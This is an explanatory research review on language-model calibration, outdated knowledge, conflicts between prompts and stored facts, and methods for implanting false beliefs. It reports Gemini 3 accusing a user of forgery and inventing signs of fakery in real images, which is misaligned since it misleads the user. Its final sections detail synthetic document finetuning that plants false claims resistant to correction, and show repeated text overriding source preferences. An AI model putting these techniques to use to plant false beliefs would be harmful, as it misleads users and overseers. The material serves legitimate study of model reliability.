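According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a stated percentage can be more reliable than the token probabilities for finetuned models, which are the ones most people use. That reliability varies a lot. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with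 internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and was severely overconfident on questions such as what the fifth word of a Harry Potter chapter is.

Newer models can be well calibrated on other tasks. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports a median expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.066 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1. But annotation depends much less on stored knowledge, because the model labels a text it is given.

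An average can also hide the worst errors. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares confidence before and after reasoning for several kinds of failure. Confidence was highest for hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models make up, averaging 0.837 before reasoning and still 0.758 afterwards.

### How a calibrated model comes to state falsehoods

Some hallucinations have no source in the training text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala argue that a calibrated model will state some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. Suppose the text gives many people's birthdays, all correctly, and 20% of these statements are about someone whose birthday appears only once. Alan Turing showed that the share of a sample made up of items that appear only once is roughly the probability that the next item will be new. So about a fifth of the birthdays in further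 text of the same kind would belong to people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A model that imitates the text well will give birthdays for such people too, and nearly all of these will be wrong because the model has no information about which of 365 days is right.

Kalai and colleagues reach a more general version through an easier task, telling valid statements from errors. Any language model can do this task if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. On an even mix of valid statements and random errors, they prove that

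error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here the error rate is how often the model generates an error, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid statements and possible errors, and δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to keep δ small for much the same reason that it produces calibration.

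For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the bound becomes, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears only once, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. With s = 20% and 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract about 2 percentage points, which leaves an error rate of at least 18% minus δ. With only a million examples they subtract about 12 points, and the guarantee is much weaker.

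The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that questions come from the same distribution as in training, and that the facts follow no pattern. Errors in real text should only make things worse. The assumption about patterns matters more, because it excludes most of spelling and arithmetic, where a model can work out cases it has never seen.

Developers can also escape the bound by letting δ grow. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything states no falsehoods, but it imitates its training text very badly. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. δ also differs from the calibration of stated confidence. A chatbot that states 10% confidence in each birthday guess and is right one time in ten has an ECE of zero and need not mislead anyone.

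Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models for much of the guessing that remains after finetuning. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance. They suggest telling the model that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

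A model's default trust in its training data leads to error when the data contains an answer that is false or out of date. An invented birthday is a poor example of this trust, because the data didn't state the birthday.

### Calibrated to the data, but not to the world

The same model can get very different calibration scores depending on whether the answer key is based on the training text or on the present world.

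Suppose a model answers 100 questions about who holds various offices, each with 95% confidence. It gets 95 right on an answer key dated to its knowledge cutoff. Since then, 20 of the posts have changed hands, and the model has seen no text about the changes. If its original errors are spread evenly, it now gets 95% of the 80 unchanged posts right, which is 76, and none of the other 20. The 19-point gap between its confidence and its accuracy comes entirely from treating old text as current, since it still reports that text as accurately as before.

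The model could close this gap without learning any new names. If it estimated that a fifth of such posts had changed holders since its cutoff, it would lower its confidence to 95% × 80% = 76%. It could improve further by identifying which posts change holders often. If all 20 changes were among 40 posts with short terms, the model should be 95% confident about the other 60 posts and 95% × 50% = 47.5% confident about these 40.

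| Confidence | Answer key | Right | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for every post | At the cutoff | 95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 95% for every post | Today | 76 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 76% for every post | Today | 76 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 95% for 60 posts, 47.5% for 40 | Today | 76 | 0 | 0.13 |

A model can learn how often offices change hands from the lists of past office-holders in its training text. To estimate how likely a name is to be out of date, it also needs today's date, or at least a guess at how long ago its cutoff was. It can make this estimate without knowing the new names, so its overconfidence when scored against today's answer key measures how far it assumes that its information is still current. The answer key based on the training text can also differ from today's key when no time has passed, if every source repeats the same myth.

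Real models show a similar pattern. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models about heads of government, football coaches, chairs of organizations and company owners in specified years. For example, when asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, one model with a 2022 cutoff named Thomas Tuchel, a former coach of the club.

Elbadry and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more options. Entropy averaged 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for outdated ones and 2.93 for invented names. The models were therefore less confident in outdated answers on average, but they were more confident in 31% of them than in the median correct answer. Methods based on confidence did little better than chance at identifying which facts had changed, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.54. That task is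 harder than telling outdated answers from correct ones, because models also get unchanged facts wrong. All six models had cutoffs in 2024 or earlier, and current models may do better.

Good calibration scores are weak evidence that a model's confidence accounts for outdated training data, because many tests leave out questions whose answers change. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* does not cover them. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) used 300 prediction-market questions about events after the models' cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.5 had an expected calibration error of 0.12, and the other four models had errors of 0.28 to 0.40. The highest, for GPT-5.2, may be an artefact of the prompt, which asked for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once, so it may have been stating its confidence in its own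 answer. Forecasting is also an easier test in one respect, because a question about next month's election makes it obvious that the training text has no answer, unlike a question about who is mayor.

### Confidence that doesn't survive pressure

High confidence is also a poor guide to whether a model will stick to an answer. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. After they added misleading text to the prompt, its accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%.

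They suspected that the model had memorized some of these facts in isolation, while others fitted into a network of related facts. To measure this, they wrote about eight neighbouring questions for each fact, covering its prerequisites, implications and associated topics. For a question about who was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, the neighbours might cover that mathematician's career. The neighbour-consistency score is

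NCB = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m)^(1/m)

where p₀ is the share of samples that answer the original question correctly and p₁ to p_m are the shares for its m neighbours. If the original is always right and four neighbours are right 100%, 100%, 50% and 25% of the time, the score is about 0.59. A single neighbour that the model never gets right brings it down to zero.

Xu and colleagues then compared the top and bottom 35% by NCB among facts that a model had answered correctly every time. In one test, simulated peers either gave a wrong answer or discussed true but irrelevant facts about the wrong candidate. Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6% on the high-scoring facts and by 28.8% on the low-scoring ones. The other three models showed gaps of similar size. All these facts had the same credence of 100% from sampling, so the neighbours added information. But even on the high-scoring facts, a single piece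 of interference reduced accuracy by 11% to 19%, so consistency with neighbours gives only partial protection.

Resistance to pressure was always the right response here, because Xu and colleagues chose facts that don't change and supplied only misleading context. But an outdated belief about who is mayor could also be fully consistent with related beliefs, such as the mayor's party and predecessor, and a model should give it up when it sees a report of the election. To make models more resistant, Xu and colleagues trained one to give the same answer with or without surrounding text. Its accuracy under pressure on newly learned facts was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the best alternative method. They warn that such training could also be used to protect false information from correction.

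### Finetuning on what the model already takes to be true

A model's own signals of truth can be useful in training. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared ways of finetuning three models with about 7 billion parameters to make fewer errors in biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions. They trained on either Wikipedia text or text the model had written itself. They split the model-written text into single claims and removed the doubtful ones, which they identified either by checking against Wikipedia or with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether a claim is true.

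For biographies by the model Mistral-7B, the share of claims that Wikipedia supported was:

| Finetuning text | Supported claims |
|---|---|
| None | 29.6% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% |
| Wikipedia, filtered by the probe | 66.9% |
| Model's own, random claims kept | 53.4% |
| Model's own, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% |
| Model's own, filtered by the probe | 76.6% |

Training on claims that passed the probe made the model more accurate than training on verified claims did, even though the claims that passed the probe contained more errors. Newman and colleagues think this is because verified text includes facts that the model hadn't already learned, and training on them encourages it to make claims about unfamiliar subjects. If so, finetuning on true text can lower the model's accuracy through this habit by more than the new facts raise it.

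Accuracy rose, but the average answer shrank from 63 claims to about 10, and the model declined to answer 29% of the time, up from 1%. Keeping randomly chosen claims also raised accuracy, to 53.4%, so some of the improvement came from saying less. Newman and colleagues call what the probe detects the model's "beliefs", but they never asked the model for its opinion. They trained the probe on labels from the Wikipedia checker, using a separate set of people and topics.

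### Asking the model outright

It would be simpler to ask a model how far it trusts its training data, and models' predictions about their own work give some idea of how much weight the answer deserves. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open geometry conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. On the 87 that turned out to be clear and still open, its average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved only 9, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have had by estimating 50% every time. It was much better at ranking the conjectures by how likely it was to solve them, with an AUROC of 0.714.

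The model chose the problems itself, which probably made the gap larger, since choosing the highest estimates tends to select overestimates. Still, a model's ranking of its abilities can be informative even when the numbers are far too high. Similarly, for trust, it may be more useful to ask a model which of its answers are most likely to be out of date (those about mayors, capital cities or boiling points) than to ask for one percentage.

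A single percentage for how much a model trusts all its training data is nearly impossible to score, and the model may only be repeating what people have written about language models. Developers can also finetune an assistant to mention its cutoff, or tell it to in a system prompt. An answer such as "mostly reliable, but possibly outdated" is therefore weak evidence of how the model treats what it learned.

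Researchers could test whether the invented model's general answer is connected to its particular ones by asking how many of its 100 answers about office-holders will be right today. Suppose it predicts 76 and then answers every question with 95% confidence. Those confidences imply 95 right answers, so its estimate has no effect on its answers and fails the criterion that a belief must be used. If its confidence in the individual answers averages about 76%, the estimate may be influencing them.

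Researchers could also give two versions of a model, with training cutoffs a year apart, today's date and ask each how many of its answers are still correct. The newer version should predict a higher number. If both predict the same number, they are probably repeating a stock answer.

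## What models do when new information contradicts their training

A knowledge conflict occurs when a model's stored knowledge supports one answer and something in its prompt, such as a document or search result, supports another. The new information may be right or wrong, so a high rate of switching to the prompt's answer is neither good nor bad in itself. The most useful experiments therefore vary the evidence.

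### How experiments build a conflict

Researchers first have to establish what the model would answer without the new information. Asking once isn't enough, because models tend to give whatever answer the question suggests. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) accepted an answer as the model's own only if the model gave it under every wording of the question they tried and rejected the rival answer.

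The researchers then need a text that contradicts the answer. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) started from 150 exam questions in psychology, economics and health, and kept 86 that had a believable wrong answer and that each of five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. A language model then wrote a document supporting the wrong answer, without being told it was wrong, and rewrote the document in styles ranging from a social media post to a scientific article.

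Most studies count how often the model gives each answer. A finer method compares the probability of an answer with and without a piece of information. Luo and colleagues also recorded whether the model's response mentioned the contradiction to the user, since a model can detect a conflict and still answer from the document.

### One sentence against a stored answer

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), the independent researcher Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions, most of them about films, books and other creative works. Each question came with one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In the simplest condition, the model read this sentence and then the question. In another, the model answered first and then read that a new source disagreed. In a third, which covered 100 of the questions, the prompt warned that the supplied text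 might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge.

The table shows how often each model repeated the false sentence. Questions are ranked by their subjects' Wikipedia page views, a rough proxy for how often those subjects appeared in the training data. "Obscure" is the bottom third and "famous" is the top third.

| | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, famous | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, famous | Told to use own knowledge |
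|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 99% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 97% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 94% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% | 72% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

The last column counts only replies that gave one of the two answers, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others.

The apparent total deference in the first two columns is weak evidence of what the models take to be true, because a statement followed by a question about it reads much like a comprehension exercise, and repeating the statement is a sensible way to do that exercise. The last column supports this reading for Claude, GPT and Gemini. When given an instruction along with the same false sentence, these models returned to the stored answer in most cases, so the sentence had not displaced it. But the instruction also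 included a warning that the document might be wrong, which a careful reader would take as evidence against the document.

Once they had given an answer, four of the five models kept it much more often for famous facts than for obscure ones. A good judge of evidence would do roughly the same. Without any document, the models got only 40% to 62% of the questions right, so their first answers on obscure subjects were often wrong guesses. But page views are only a proxy for a model's confidence in its answer, which Jeripity Venkata did not measure. The prompts also differed in more than whether the model had already answered. Only the prompt that followed an answer included a notice that a new source disagreed, and this notice may have made the model warier of the source.

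### Plausible and implausible contradictions

Sun and colleagues varied how believable the contradiction was. They used questions for which reference texts support more than one answer. The plausible contradiction was the answer the model didn't favour, together with its supporting passage. For the implausible one, they had a language model rewrite a passage into something absurd. For example, if a model says a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction is that Mars's gravity made them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did.

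When told to rely only on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 gave its original answer to 89.2% of questions if the accompanying passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. The plausible contradictions came from real disagreements between sources, so some of the changed answers may have been improvements, even though they broke the instruction. When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on those that agreed with its original answers. These results suggest that it can't fully set aside either its own knowledge or the passage.

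In Luo and colleagues' multiple-choice test, the models mostly adopted the false answer, and only about a third of their replies mentioned a contradiction. Claude and GPT kept their stored answers most often. In a second test, with realistic tasks such as drafting an official leaflet, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about 25% of the most plausible ones. The models themselves scored the documents' plausibility. The high scores are a little odd, because every document contradicted something the models reliably got right, and a reader who remembered the right answer would be unlikely to find the document plausible. It seems that models don't always use their stored knowledge to assess what they are reading.

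Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open-weight models in the study noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. Some models rated a document as fully plausible when asked directly, then objected to it when given a task that relied on it. Counting only final answers and asking only for plausibility ratings would therefore miss different parts of the resistance.

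### Whose word counts

When two documents disagree about something the model has never read about, it can't use stored knowledge of the subject to choose between them. Any preference must come from the documents or from what the model has learned about their sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open-weight models on 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional entities such as people, buildings and companies. The two tables in a pair differed in one attribute, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two values. They showed each pair in both orders because models tend to favour one position.

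Schuster and colleagues measured the preference for a source as

preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

where A is the value in one of the tables. If a model gives A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 58% when a government agency backs A and a social media user backs the alternative, the preference for the agency is 8 points. The subtraction removes any liking for A that has nothing to do with its source.

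Overall, the models preferred government agencies, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. The preferences persisted when the models could choose "Can't be answered". Most models seldom chose that option, even though nothing in the tables showed which answer was correct.

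Schuster and colleagues then repeated the weaker source's claim by setting one table from a government agency against two identical tables from social media.

| Social media side | Average shift in preference | Preferred side |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, table printed twice | 33.90 points | Social media |
| Two users, table printed once | 6.17 points | Government |
| One user, table printed twice | 30.04 points | Social media |

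A second independent witness adds evidence that a second copy of the first witness's testimony does not. The models nonetheless shifted a lot when the same text appeared twice and only a little when a second witness was added. Anyone who can get a claim into a prompt twice can therefore override the models' preference for better sources.

An instruction to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original order. Finetuning worked better on Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models. Schuster and colleagues trained a copy of the model to give the same probabilities when a table was repeated as the original gave when it wasn't. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.55 in comparisons between a government source and no source. It also reduced the preference for the government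 source, from 29.6 points to 21.5. The method also worked on kinds of source that the training hadn't included.

All 13 models are at least a generation behind current ones and had to answer without reasoning first, so newer models may handle repetition better. The results show which sources the models preferred when answering, not how much they learned from each source in training. When Schuster and colleagues asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the models' answers significantly reversed the preference shown in their choices in 38 of 195 comparisons.

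### Gemini and the year 2025

Contradictions about the present date met much more resistance. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, a repost of TechCrunch's report, describes how Karpathy tried to convince Gemini 3 of the date with news articles, images and Google search results. The model's replies accused him of uploading AI-generated fakes and listed "dead giveaways" in the images. Once he turned on the search tool, which he had forgotten to do, the model confirmed the headlines he had shown it, apologized and wrote that its internal clock had been wrong.

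Search did not always fully resolve the conflict with training data. In February 2026 a user asked Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War and read both the reply and a summary of the model's reasoning. The reply was correct, but the reasoning treated news results from 2026 as signs of satire or an alternate reality. On another question, the reasoning treated the search results as almost certainly simulated and the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further evidence of a test. The user nearly always got a reasonable answer, but the model first reasoned at length about the present as if it were hypothetical.

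The LessWrong post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports a similar case. Gemini 3 was editing a draft of the author's nonfiction newsletter about recent events in AI, and in its reasoning it classified the draft as fiction set in 2025.

In the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user describes showing this earlier model a picture from a security camera, and the model said the picture had the wrong year. The user played along and gave it what may have been good evidence of knowing the future. The model then accepted that the information came from 2025, but still placed itself in April 2024 and treated the user as someone sending messages back in time.

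### What Bayes' rule says about the date

It is tempting to conclude that these models distrust their users. Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which evidence should change a credence, shows that this needn't be so. In terms of odds, the rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that the current year is later than the model's cutoff year, and the evidence is a set of news articles from a user. If the articles are 50 times more probable when the claim is true than when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 50.

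| Credence before the articles | Prior odds | Odds after the articles | Credence after the articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 50 to 99 | 34% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 450 to 1 | 99.8% |

The user's articles have the same weight in both rows, but the model that starts at 1% still concludes that they are probably fake. It would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 891 to reach 90%, while the model that starts at 90% would reach 98% with a ratio of 5. The fault may therefore be the model's prior about when people are using it, and a model with a better prior could be quite suspicious of its users and still get the year right.

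A reasonable prior for the current date is easy to work out. Suppose a model's training text ends in December 2024, the developer releases the model nine months later, and people use it evenly over the following 18 months. One-sixth of the conversations then take place in 2025, two-thirds in 2026, one-sixth in 2027 and none in 2024. The model's training text can't include its release date, but it can include information about earlier models and how long after their cutoffs people were using them.

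Training on text doesn't obviously produce this prior. In text that stops in 2024, nearly every passage that describes 2025 or 2026 as the present is a forecast or fiction. For a model predicting more of that text, "this is fiction" is a good guess about a passage set in 2026. It becomes a bad guess only when people start using the model, because real documents from those years now exist. This could explain why Gemini's reasoning so often settled on fiction or a scenario, though confirming it would require searching the training data.

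More documents from the same user add less evidence than independent ones would, because someone who forges one article may well forge several. Two independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 50 each would take the first model from 1% to 96%, but Karpathy's articles, images and screenshots were far from independent. Results from the model's own search are harder for a user to fake. If they had a ratio of 10,000, they would take the same model from 1% to 99%.

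That works only if the model treats the search tool as genuine. If it assigns substantial probability to the whole conversation, including the search results, being a test, then results dated 2026 are almost as likely to appear in 2024 as in 2026, and the likelihood ratio falls towards 1. This possibility is reasonable to consider, since Luo and colleagues, among others, test models with fabricated documents.

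Gemini 3's response went further than this calculation justifies. A model with a credence of 34% that the year was later should say that it can't tell what year it is, and perhaps ask for a search tool. To be 99% sure of a trick after seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of 50, it would need to have started with a credence of about 0.02% that the year was later. A low prior also doesn't explain why Gemini 3 reported signs of forgery in real images. The model seems to have reached its conclusion first and then made up details to support it.

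### Remedies for the wrong date

Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends adding two clauses to the system prompt for Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model in the Gemini 3 family. The first instructs the model to use the current date in its searches and to remember that the year is 2026. The second gives its knowledge cutoff as January 2025.

The year is evidence about the present, which a model can discount, as Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning did when it treated the date in the prompt as part of a test. Stating the cutoff changes the model's prior, because unfamiliar news is to be expected if the training text stops in January 2025. Giving both makes the gap between the training data and the present explicit. Developers also need to update the year in Google's clause every January, unless their software fills in the date automatically.

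Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* recommends a stricter instruction. It warns that the model may go back to its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by saying that crabs are fictional. It advises developers to declare the supplied text the only source of truth and to forbid the model from using its own knowledge. With that instruction, a model would probably accept a 2026 news report, but it would also accept a forged one. When Jeripity Venkata told the five models to use only the document, those that gave either the correct answer or the document's false one always gave the false one.

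A fix in one product may also be missing from another. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes asking Gemini to convert a website to another format. The model offered to add references on recent events, but the links led nowhere, and it explained that it had treated 2026 as the future. The Gemini web app gave the same user several current links.

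### Belief, habit or suspicion

The date errors could come from a belief about the present, a habit of continuing text in familiar ways, or training to guard against manipulation.

If a model has a belief about the present, the belief should affect tasks in which nobody mentions the date. The coding case fits this, although the only evidence about the cause is the model's explanation afterwards. A better test would give a model a dozen tasks that depend on the year without mentioning it, such as writing a copyright notice, working out the age of someone born in 1990 or choosing the latest version of a program. If all the results implied 2024, and all of them changed to 2026 once the model had accepted good evidence, that would be strong evidence that it was using a single assumption about the date.

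An error caused by habit would appear less consistently than one caused by a false belief about the year. Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026) reports that in January 2026 several systems wrongly denied that the next year was 2027. Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, gave the current year as 2026 but still put 2027 two years away. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the full date correctly and made the same mistake, then corrected itself. GPT-5.2 also corrected itself, and Gemini 3 got the question right. A false belief about the year can't explain an answer that states the right year. More likely, "No, 2027 is not next year" was a familiar reply because it had been true in every earlier year. Researchers could check for a habit by rewording the question, for instance by asking which year follows the current one. If the error comes and goes with the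 wording, it is probably a habit.

Trained suspicion would explain why the model accused its user of forgery, which being wrong about the date doesn't by itself explain. Developers train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page, and this training might make a model wary of anything strange in its prompt. But the available evidence is against a general distrust of what users supply. Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated Jeripity Venkata's false sentences more readily than any other model once it had committed to an answer, and Gemini 3.5 Flash adopted Luo and colleagues' false documents more often than GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 5 did. Karpathy tested a different model, so this evidence isn't decisive. Researchers could test for general suspicion by giving Gemini 3 some articles about an equally surprising event from before its training cutoff,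 such as a small town changing its name in 2019. A generally suspicious model should call those articles fake too.

Researchers could test the Bayes' rule explanation separately by changing the model's prior without revealing the date. Before showing the model any articles, they would tell it only that people usually use language models for a year or two after their cutoffs. They would then present the same evidence that Karpathy did, with the search tool off. If the model accepted the year, its prior was at fault. If it still called the articles fakes, the researchers could repeat the test and ask it to estimate the year before showing it anything. If it estimated 2026 but then rejected articles from 2026, that would point to suspicion of the articles themselves.

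## Changing what a model takes to be true

Karpathy's search results changed what Gemini 3 wrote about the date, but only in that conversation. A developer who wants a model to treat a claim as true wherever it comes up has three main options. The first is to state the claim in every system prompt. The second is model editing, which alters chosen weights to replace one stored fact with another. The third is synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which trains the model on machine-written documents. The cake model was trained this way.

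Slocum and colleagues compared these methods by belief depth, which is how far an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They divide it into generality (whether the model uses the claim in related tasks), robustness (whether the claim survives scrutiny and argument) and internal representation (which researchers read from the model's activations). They implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The claims fell into four classes of plausibility.

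| Class | Example of a false claim | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing in the training text |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
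| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

Each claim came with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it is true. If the claim were that gravity weakens with the cube of the distance, rather than the square as it really does, the description could cover whether a year still lasts 365 days. Settling such questions in advance can keep the claim from clashing with everything else the model has learned.

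### Prompts and edits

For the prompting method, Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and kept the most effective one. This takes little compute and doesn't change the model's weights.

For model editing they used AlphaEdit, which treats a weight matrix in the network as a lookup table. The network represents the subject of a sentence as a list of numbers, the key k. Multiplying the key by the matrix W gives another list, the value v, which later layers use to produce the answer. To replace 350°F with 450°F, AlphaEdit looks for a change Δ to the matrix such that

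(W + Δ) k_cake = v_450, and Δk = 0 for the keys of facts that should stay the same

In a toy version, each key has two numbers and the value is a temperature. W is (400, −50), and the key is (1, 0) for bread and (1, 1) for cake. Multiplying W by each key gives 400 for bread and 400 − 50 = 350 for cake. To keep bread at 400, the first number in Δ has to be 0. Adding Δ = (0, 100) to W then changes cake to 450 and leaves bread at 400.

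This kind of editing works for facts with a short subject and a short object, such as the capital of France. To implant a whole description, Slocum and colleagues had to break it into one-sentence claims. A short claim like "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment. In a longer claim, the key also encodes the words before the subject, so the edit attaches the new value partly to that wording. Making many more edits per claim did not consistently improve the results.

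### Making the documents

For the cake claim, SDF works as follows.

1. The researchers prepare the description of a world in which bakers use 450°F, including reasons and consequences.
2. A language model lists types of document that could mention the temperature, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and then comes up with specific ideas for each type.
3. The language model writes the documents, which average about 500 tokens, and then criticizes and revises each one.
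4. The researchers put the same short tag at the start of every document and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. They finetune the model on 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining but leaving the tag out of the loss.

The synthetic documents come to about 20 million tokens per claim and cost roughly $80 to generate with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Removing contradictions and stating the claim more directly made them much more effective, while making them more realistic mattered far less.

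The tag and the web pages are there to stop the model from bringing up cake temperatures all the time. Without the web pages, every training document would be about baking, and the model would learn that text is usually about baking. The tag signals that a baking document is coming, and because the loss excludes the tag, the model doesn't learn to produce it. The model can therefore learn what the documents contain without learning to start one unprompted.

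### Using the claim in other tasks

To test whether the belief generalized, Slocum and colleagues gave the models practical tasks that depended on the claim, such as making a web page with a sample recipe. They also asked about its consequences without mentioning it, for example by asking about temperature safety rules in a commercial bakery. In Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations from a chain of assumptions, the model might have to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, where hotter ovens would wear out sooner. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response was consistent with the false claim or with the truth, and unclear responses didn't count.

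Prompting and SDF both led models to use the false claims widely, although models used egregious claims less in practical tasks. AlphaEdit mostly failed to do this. One implanted claim was that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence. When a user asked whether a finance degree should require psychology and neuroscience courses, the SDF model recommended them and cited the invented research behind the claim. The AlphaEdit model weighed the arguments on both sides and never mentioned Fibonacci.

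Single Fermi estimates are harder to interpret. When the user asked for the yearly tuition revenue of degrees combining psychology and finance in the northeastern United States, the SDF model estimated about $66 million and the AlphaEdit model about $23 million. The prompted model, which also mentioned the Fibonacci claim in its reasoning, estimated $23 million too. The difference may have come from guesses about enrolment rather than from the claim.

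Results for claims about events after the cutoff also need some care, because the unmodified model already agreed with many of those claims. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, so a false version in which nothing happened was often more plausible than the truth.

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of document variety by keeping the number of documents at 40,000 and changing how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document paraphrased the same description. Variety made little difference on direct questions, but models trained on varied documents did much better on questions about consequences and on Fermi estimates. So a model can answer direct questions about a claim as intended without having connected the claim to much else.

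One could object that, with 40,000 varied documents, some of the "consequences" were probably in the training text, so the model didn't have to infer them. This objection is fair for the bakery questions but weaker for the results in other languages. The documents were all in English, but the models agreed with the implanted claims just as often when Slocum and colleagues asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean.

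### Holding the claim under pressure

In one test, the researchers challenged the implanted claims by telling the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Across the 24 claims, this warning lowered agreement substantially for prompted models but only slightly for SDF models. For example, one false claim was that Kansas voters had passed an August 2022 amendment removing abortion rights from the state constitution, by 52% to 48%. Voters actually rejected it. After the warning, the prompted model gave the real result, while the SDF model repeated the false one.

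SDF models also usually failed to find the error when asked to criticize a text that contained the claim, except when the claim was among the least plausible. In four-turn debates with Claude 4 Sonnet, they often defended their position with details from the description. In at least one debate, about Kansas, the position was easier to defend because the opponent questioned how such a narrow win could have had immediate legal effects and did not cite the real result.

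These tests help answer the objection that the SDF model is only pretending. Slocum and colleagues told an unmodified model to pretend that each claim was true. It did well on plain questions but poorly once they asked it to examine its own reasoning. They also set up situations in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. In those situations, the pretending model gave the false answer much less often than the SDF model for subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff.

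Egregious claims were less stable. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called the law false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Schwitzgebel's concept of in-between belief describes this model better than saying that it believes the law or that it doesn't.

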